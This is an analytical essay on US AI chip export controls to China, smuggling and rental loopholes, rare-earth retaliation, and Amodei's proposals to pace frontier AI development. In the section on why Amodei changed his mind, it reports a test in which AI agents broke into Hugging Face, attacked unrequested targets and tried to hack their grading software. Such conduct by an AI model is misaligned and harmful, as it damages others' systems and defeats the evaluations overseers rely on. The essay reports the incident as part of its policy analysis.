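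Shipments in 2026 allow a rough check. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of the year, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman who opposes the three bills. That is at most 1.9 times as many. If Huawei's computing power kept growing at that rate, Nvidia's would have to grow 3.8-fold in a year for Huawei's to fall from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's. Better chips could provide some of that growth, but the 2% figure still looks less certain than the 4%.

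Anthropic cites an 11-fold compute advantage from a study that it doesn't name in its text. The figure assumes tighter export controls, so it isn't evidence of what the existing ones have achieved.

Some Chinese developers have openly acknowledged the shortage. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. He said American laboratories devoted enormous computing power to next-generation research, while Chinese ones used most of theirs to serve customers. If that is typical, the shortage cuts into research first, as the compounding argument implies.

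Executives who want government help or permission to import chips have a reason to emphasise shortages. Anthropic takes their complaints at face value but suggests that Chinese officials who call the controls futile are trying to influence American policy. It may be right about both, but if it treats statements this way, almost nothing anyone in China says could count as evidence against the controls.

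Because China makes so few chips, even a small amount of computing power from abroad can shorten the American lead considerably. Suppose the United States and its allies produce 100 units of computing power and China produces 4, a ratio of 25. The formula and growth rate implied by the Institute for Progress's estimate would then give a lead of about 15 months. If Chinese companies obtain another 6 units through smuggling, renting or legal sales, the ratio drops to 10 and the lead to about 11 months. A further 10 units would reduce the lead only to about seven and a half months.

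By the same formula, a widening chip gap could lengthen the lead even without self-improving AI. If the ratio doubled from 25 to 50 in a year, as McGuire's projection implies, the lead would grow by about three months. The ratio would have to double every year for the lead to keep growing at that rate.

### How chips get through

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he maintained that his company had obeyed the law (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He has a commercial reason to play the problem down, so his admission is strong evidence that smuggling happens, though it doesn't show how much.

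Federal prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers were diverted in the Supermicro case. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, spent billions of dollars on Nvidia chips, and press reports allege that many of them went to Chinese companies. Megaspeed says no verifiable evidence supports the reports, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid China Chip Scandal*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, yet its CEO, Jensen Huang, said that November that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Senators pressed him on the contradiction, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

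In his DeepSeek essay, Amodei assumed that smugglers could hide about $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. If prosecutors are right, one group moved about $2.5 billion of servers. Total smuggling could still be well short of the tens of billions of dollars that he thought powerful AI would require. But Chinese companies rented many more chips than were smuggled, and they didn't need to hide the rentals.

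The renting grew out of a gap in the October 2023 rules, which covered chips exported "for an entity" based in China but didn't say whether that included chips in another country that a Chinese company used over the internet. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is at least 17 times the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. It is a rough upper limit on what Chinese companies would have spent on renting, since the rule also slows sales to other customers in the five countries.

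The limit of about 750 chips is low enough to affect serious training. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, about 2.7 times the limit. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a company can't easily avoid it by splitting a training run between sites, though it could still rent small amounts of computing power from unconnected suppliers.

A court might decide that BIS exceeded its powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, because the supplier doesn't ship anything to the customer. BIS had also asked Congress for a law extending its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. It now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited the practice.

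Officials have also disagreed about how strictly to apply the rules. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed BIS to issue it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused the Commerce Department of frustrating attempts to blacklist Megaspeed for months. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump told Fox News in November that the United States might sell China Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best. Controls would have to last for years for a lead to compound, and Washington has rarely kept one policy that long.

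Tracking chips might help enforce the controls. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called the idea untested and possibly infeasible. But Eastland reports that on the Monday before Huang's hearing, Nvidia said it would require many foreign cloud companies to install software that can show American auditors where its chips are.

### The case for selling chips to China

Huang called the controls "a failure" in May 2025, and his argument rests on more than Nvidia's wish for customers. AI developers write software for particular chips, and most of them, in China as elsewhere, learned on Nvidia's. As long as they can buy those chips, they have little reason to rewrite their software for Huawei's. Huawei then has less revenue to spend on research and fewer customers to find faults in its chips, while Washington keeps the power to cut off supplies in a crisis. A ban pushes Chinese customers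 to Huawei. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim of limited sales was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

Other officials made similar arguments. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea that human-level AI was imminent "effectively proven wrong". If he is right, the United States has no near-term deadline, and the important question is whose technology the world uses in 2040. Much of the disagreement over chips is therefore about when powerful AI will arrive.

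Paul Triolo, a technology consultant who has criticised the controls in the Cairo Review and elsewhere, argues that they take revenue from American and allied companies, push Chinese firms that used to prefer foreign suppliers into working with Huawei, and make it harder for the American and Chinese governments to cooperate on AI safety. China's government had wanted a domestic chip industry for years, and in Triolo's view the controls led private companies to want one too.

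Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell from about 95% to 50% in roughly four years, by Huang's figures. The research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of the market for AI servers in China to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). A seller that can't legally offer its best products will lose market share even if its rivals don't improve, so these figures are only limited evidence that the controls have spurred Chinese chipmakers to improve. The growth in Huawei's shipments is better evidence, as is the judgement of Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, that China has made real progress on a domestic supply chain since 2022.

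The former congressman in Townhall cites a precedent from 1998, when he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles after reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American restrictions. AI chips are harder to replace, since China would need its own version of ASML's most advanced machines. The precedent applies better to the Match Act, which would give ASML and Tokyo Electron a reason to remove American parts from their equipment. ASML still expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026.

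Chhabra responded to the dependence argument by saying that Beijing would never accept dependence on American chips. He told the Senate that the Chinese leadership would tolerate only other countries' addiction to Chinese technology, and would buy American chips only until it could replace them. Beijing's handling of the H200 largely supports his view. It kept out most of the 600,000 chips stranded in Hong Kong, even though they slightly outnumber those Huawei shipped in China in half a year.

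Beijing's refusal also supports part of Huang's argument, since Chinese officials would have had less reason to block imports they thought were harmless to Huawei, though they also reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in the chips. Selling to China might well hold its chipmakers back, but only if its government allows enough sales. Beijing can let in chips when its laboratories need them and block them when Huawei needs customers, so Washington has much less influence than the word "addicted" suggests.

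Supporters of chip sales to China can argue that the controls themselves made Beijing so wary of American supply, because a customer who has seen four years of bans and reversals will look for another supplier. They are probably right, but a new American promise to keep selling would not restore China's trust.

Selling older chips to China also narrows the gap more than might be expected from their age, because a laboratory can often use several older chips in place of a new one if it can connect them well and pay for the extra electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so a rule that keeps its chips one generation behind does little to preserve the gap unless it also limits how many China can buy.

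### Retaliation with rare earths

China refines most of the world's rare earths, which are used in magnets for motors, missiles and drones. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exporting them. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of the month, China suspended the new controls for a year. In return, according to Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι*, the United States suspended a recent rule extending its technology export controls to Chinese companies' subsidiaries.

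The truce now runs until January 2027, but it hasn't restored normal trade. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States were still about 75% below their level before the controls, according to HeadTopics' *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the remote-access rule. It had suspended a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

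A country that gained six months in AI but couldn't get magnets for its drones might be no stronger, which is a serious problem for Anthropic's argument. Chhabra thinks concessions would only make things worse, because America would keep supplying advanced technology in exchange for licenses to buy basic commodities until China no longer needed the technology. Which government can hold out longer depends on whether the United States and its allies can build mines and refineries faster than China can build a chip industry. They probably can, since refining is a much older and simpler technology, but the shortage would hurt American factories in the meantime.

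The threat hasn't stopped Washington from tightening its rules. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September that the administration had kept national security export controls out of its trade talks with China, and the remote-access rule followed two months later. But the subsidiaries rule shows that retaliation can work, and a president who wants a trade deal may give way again.

### Whether Anthropic's interest discredits its argument

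Transformer traces how American technology companies have used competition with China to ask for military contracts, lighter regulation and public money. In 2017 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, told US intelligence officials that China had begun a huge project to build human-level AI and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a California bill on AI safety testing warned that the bill would let China take the lead.

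Anthropic has mostly used China to argue for export controls, but it also stands to gain from them. Controls weaken Chinese competitors and may leave more chips for American buyers. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the remote-access rule wouldn't reduce Nvidia's total revenue, because the company already had more orders than it could fill. Chips that Chinese companies can't rent will therefore go to other customers, and Anthropic is one of the companies that want them. Chhabra also has a personal stake, because he was, according to Transformer, among the officials whose work led to the October 2022 controls.

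Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic, which makes its criticism of the company more credible. Its article also points out that China's main plan for AI is about using it throughout the economy and doesn't mention human-level AI, and that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power. If China isn't racing to build human-level AI, Anthropic may be exaggerating the urgency. But several Chinese companies say they want to build it, and their government could change its plans.

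Anthropic's opponents have at least as much at stake. Senator Jim Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier Banks bill that would have given American customers priority in buying AI chips. Amodei's Davos remark was also somewhat risky for Anthropic, because Nvidia supplies some of its chips and had agreed two months earlier to invest up to $10 billion in the company.

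Anthropic's self-interest matters less where other people can check its claims. Much of the case that China is short of chips comes from outside the company, including Huawei's product plans, Chinese developers' complaints and Huang's admission under oath. The case that AI is speeding up AI research depends much more on Anthropic's own surveys, private tests and unreleased models, so readers have more reason to discount it.

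## Whether the leader can slow down without losing its lead

In September 2026 Amodei asked American AI companies, including his own, to slow down, but he still wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. When he had argued against selling chips to China, he had mostly described AI that builds better AI as an advantage for whoever had it first, though he had also listed automated research among the dangers governments should test for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

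### Why he changed his mind

Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test in July. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the software that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over much of the internet by infecting computers and controlling them remotely.

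Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because developers wouldn't have known what to do with the extra time. Models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models offer a great deal to study. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers spent it on safety.

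### Three steps and a limit

In the first step, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety rules during training as well as before release, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this step alone. In the second step, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would need government help, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals can agree on. In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

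In the second step, the lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei accepts this limit. He insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He therefore asks Washington to enlarge the lead while companies use up some of it by slowing down. NDTV quotes him as wanting the lead "as large as possible", and his requests include the familiar ones on chips, smuggling and distillation.

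### How much time the lead could buy

For a rough calculation based on the estimates of China's lag, suppose China is seven months behind and would be 13 months behind if it couldn't copy American advances. If American companies stopped improving their models and Chinese developers kept their present speed, China would catch up in seven months. But with no new American models to copy, Chinese developers might have to close the whole gap through their own research, which would take 13 months.

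| | China keeps its present speed | China relies on its own research |
|---|---|---|
| **Time until China draws level if American companies stop** | 7 months | 13 months |
| **Time until China draws level if American companies go at half speed** | 14 months | 26 months |
| **Extra time for safety work in either case** | 7 months | 13 months |

Going at half speed for 14 months would give the same extra time as stopping for seven. American companies would still make seven months' worth of progress during the 14 months, so they would reach any given capability seven months late. But a gradual slowdown would give researchers new models to study along the way, which fits Amodei's reason for wanting the time.

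If the United States wanted to finish three months ahead of China, it could slow down by 4 to 10 months, which is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. With the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic thinks tighter chip controls could secure, it could slow down by 9 to 21 months, even if China kept up its speed. This extra time is the best argument for combining pacing with chip controls.

Curbs on distillation would make it more likely that the United States could slow down for the full 13 months in the table, because Chinese developers could no longer catch up faster by copying. They wouldn't allow a longer slowdown, which would require the United States to widen the gap in chips.

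Slowing down also becomes riskier as the lead shrinks. By the last months, Chinese developers would have models nearly as good as the American ones and could use them to speed up their own research. If American companies were still limiting automated research and Chinese companies weren't, China could quickly overtake the United States.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks no realistic American lead would be long enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, and therefore probably a deal with China. Amodei and Lifland agree that a lead can provide time for safety work but disagree about how much time is needed, which nobody can reliably estimate.

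### A promise to pause that depends on being ahead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic had already dropped that pledge in February 2026 and made pausing depend on whether it had a significant lead over its competitors.

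The reasoning is the same as Amodei's about China. If a company stops while less careful rivals are level with it, those rivals take the lead and the world may be no safer. But the new policy requires least of Anthropic when competitors are close, which is when the danger of rushing is greatest. The leading companies overtake one another so often that Anthropic may seldom be far enough ahead for the condition to apply.

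In his November sequel to the pacing essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That promise had no condition about competitors. He didn't explain how it fits with the February policy or what evidence would change the company's mind.

If Anthropic paused alone, the United States would lose little of its lead, because OpenAI and Google would keep developing their models. For the same reason, the pause would do little to slow progress at the frontier. The second of Amodei's three steps is meant to solve this problem by having the companies slow down together. The size of the US lead over China would then start to matter.

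### A 14-day wait and a six-week delay

The November essay proposed American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The text Lifland quotes would let the government block a frontier model's training or its use inside the company, as well as its release. In June, Amodei had proposed letting the government block only deployment. The change brings him closer to Tegmark, who wanted safety standards to cover development too.

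Under the speed limit, a company that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version, which Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* describes as a sign of how much pressure the company is under from investors and rivals.

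A fixed wait slows development more as the time between models gets shorter. If a new generation takes three and a half months, a 14-day wait adds at most 13% to the cycle. If AI cuts the cycle to one month, the same wait adds up to 47%. The real effect is smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model.

Lifland's group has estimated how much delay each measure would cause, though with wide margins of error:

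| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The figures for the longer wait are based on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If only American companies observed the wait and China kept its present speed, the United States would lose about two months of a seven-month lead by the time AI could do all AI research. By the time AI could do nearly all office work, the United States would have lost at least half of its lead. It could tolerate that loss, but would have little lead left for further precautions.

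Waiting periods also make the lead less durable, because a company that has to wait three months before using its best model to build the next one loses much of the head start that is meant to compound. If only the United States adopted the rule, its lead would depend more on having more chips. If China adopted it too, the rule's greatest benefit might be that neither country could get far ahead so easily.

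Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its goals and behaviour match what people intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland used a model to estimate that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Both could be right, because a company can lose customers by releasing a product late while its researchers keep finding better methods to use when training begins.

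The six-week delay may do more to preserve the American lead than to reduce it. Reuters reports that it let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Many were probably minor, but if the work prevented a theft of model weights, the delay would be well worth it.

### Less computing power or later releases

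ChinaTalk concluded that slowing down is more compatible with the United States staying ahead than people tend to think. It used two scenarios to test the common assumption that if the United States slowed down, China would carry on at about the same speed and eventually take the lead. In the first, the government limits the computing power that companies can use for development, or their use of AI to automate research. In the second, companies develop models as fast as before but hold them back longer for safety tests.

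ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a good part of its lead in the first scenario, but not all of it. This is partly because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before, so a developer can give up a large share of its compute and fall only a little behind. Under the formula used earlier to convert compute into months, the United States would be about 13 months ahead with 16 times China's compute if nobody copied. If its companies gave up half their compute, they would still have eight times as much as China and a lead of just under ten months. If they gave up three quarters, the lead would be about six and a half months.

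Chinese developers would still copy, so the actual leads would be shorter. If copying recovered half the lag, as the Institute for Progress estimates it does now, cutting American compute in half would leave a lead of about five months. The formula also leaves out compounding, which would make the loss from giving up half the compute grow each year. Under Anthropic's own theory, this kind of slowdown therefore looks more damaging to the American lead than it does in ChinaTalk's analysis.

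*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 article by Astral Codex Ten, estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth a lead of one to two years and argues that safety rules would reduce that lead only slightly. The argument is persuasive for tests and audits, which take modest amounts of money and time. It applies less to pacing, which is meant to give up months of progress.

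In the second scenario, ChinaTalk expects later releases to preserve the true American lead and perhaps widen it, because Chinese developers would have to wait longer to learn from each American model. But the lead would look much smaller. In the earlier example, the true lag was nine months but the public lag was seven, because American companies held their models for three months and Chinese companies for one. If American companies started holding models for nine months and Chinese developers kept their speed, the public lag would shrink to one month while the true lag stayed at nine. Politicians who follow public rankings might conclude that the United States had lost its lead through caution and demand that companies stop delaying releases.

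ChinaTalk itself says that delaying releases isn't pacing. Companies could use the unreleased models to build better ones, so the self-improvement that alarmed Amodei would continue in private. Hospitals and software makers would also wait longer for models that can find flaws in their systems. Spies would have more time and more reason to steal each model before its release.

ChinaTalk argues that its findings strengthen the case for the United States to regulate AI without first reaching an agreement with China. That is right if Chinese progress depends on American progress. But Chinese developers could reduce that dependence by hiring more researchers or buying more data, and an American slowdown would give them good reason to try. A slowdown of a few months therefore looks much safer than an open-ended one.

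### Opposition from Trump and Beijing

President Trump rejected the September proposal. He said that "whoever wins AI wins" and that the United States had to keep its advantage over China, according to Kumari. But the H200 chip sales he approved would shorten the U.S. lead. He and Amodei both want to stop China from catching up, as NDTV points out, but Amodei wants stricter controls.

The industry was more receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the September essay, and that Altman promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI. But the November proposals had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) in the conservative magazine National Review. A company risks much less by supporting a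 slower pace in general terms than by accepting a law that lets the government stop its training runs.

Even a willing government might struggle to keep up. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Leicht and Singer (2026) warn that AI is moving faster than most institutions, including governments, can manage. An agency with the power to extend a waiting period would have only weeks to understand a new model's abilities before the period ended.

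China's Commerce Ministry replied to Amodei within two days. Beijing cast his plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accusing Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI, preserve an American monopoly on frontier AI and shut China out of global AI governance. The first accusation is largely accurate, because he openly wants to limit what Chinese developers can build, but the last is unfair, since his third step is to negotiate with governments such as China's.

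The plan looks like a bad deal from China's point of view. China would have to accept a larger American lead now in return for talks later, while American companies would decide how much of that lead to give up by slowing down. A Chinese official could refuse these terms even while sharing all of Amodei's fears about self-improving AI.

### Whether a larger lead would make agreement easier

Anthropic expects a larger lead to make Beijing more willing to cooperate on safety. The Institute for Progress agrees that it would help. In its *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend extending the lead to allow more time for managing risks and to give the United States more leverage in negotiations. The argument is plausible, because a country has good reason to want limits on the leader when it is falling behind, but little reason to accept limits on itself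 when it is about to overtake.

But the United States can turn its leverage into an agreement only if it is willing to offer something in return. The most obvious offer would be to relax the chip controls in exchange for verifiable limits. In his November essay, however, Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". If the controls stay, Washington would have to offer something else, perhaps limits on its own companies or a share of AI's medical benefits. If it offers nothing that China wants, a larger lead mainly gives Beijing a reason to catch up.

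Chip controls could also make an agreement harder to verify. Inspectors enforcing a limit on compute would need to know where the chips were, and owners of smuggled chips try hardest to hide them. Tracking the chips would help, and so would the verification technology that Fist and colleagues want governments to develop for countries that don't trust each other. On the other hand, fewer chips in China would mean less to inspect.

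Lifland would reverse Amodei's order. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the US government tried to slow China down. A pause would be a more convincing signal than a request for tighter controls. It would also be risky, but by the figures above, the United States could stop for three or four months and still be ahead if the talks failed.

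Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. His answer would matter to Beijing, because an agreement could remove his objection if it rests only on fear of China. If he would still want to press on for AI's benefits, he could support a joint slowdown at most.

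The American and Chinese governments have so far discussed AI but have not agreed to slow its development. They held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, the governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, with the next due by November. The American side called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei praised the incident channel in the sequel to his essay.

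The United States had strict chip controls during all of this, so controls evidently don't prevent every kind of cooperation. But a hotline doesn't slow either country's progress in AI or require inspections. The dispute over chips also continued, and Washington issued its remote-access rule in November.

A joint slowdown would require much more openness than either country has shown. According to Zvi, even American companies that have promised evaluators the same access as employees haven't fully provided it, partly to protect their trade secrets. Chinese companies would have more to fear from foreign inspectors, and American companies would worry that Chinese inspectors might take home the methods that keep them ahead.
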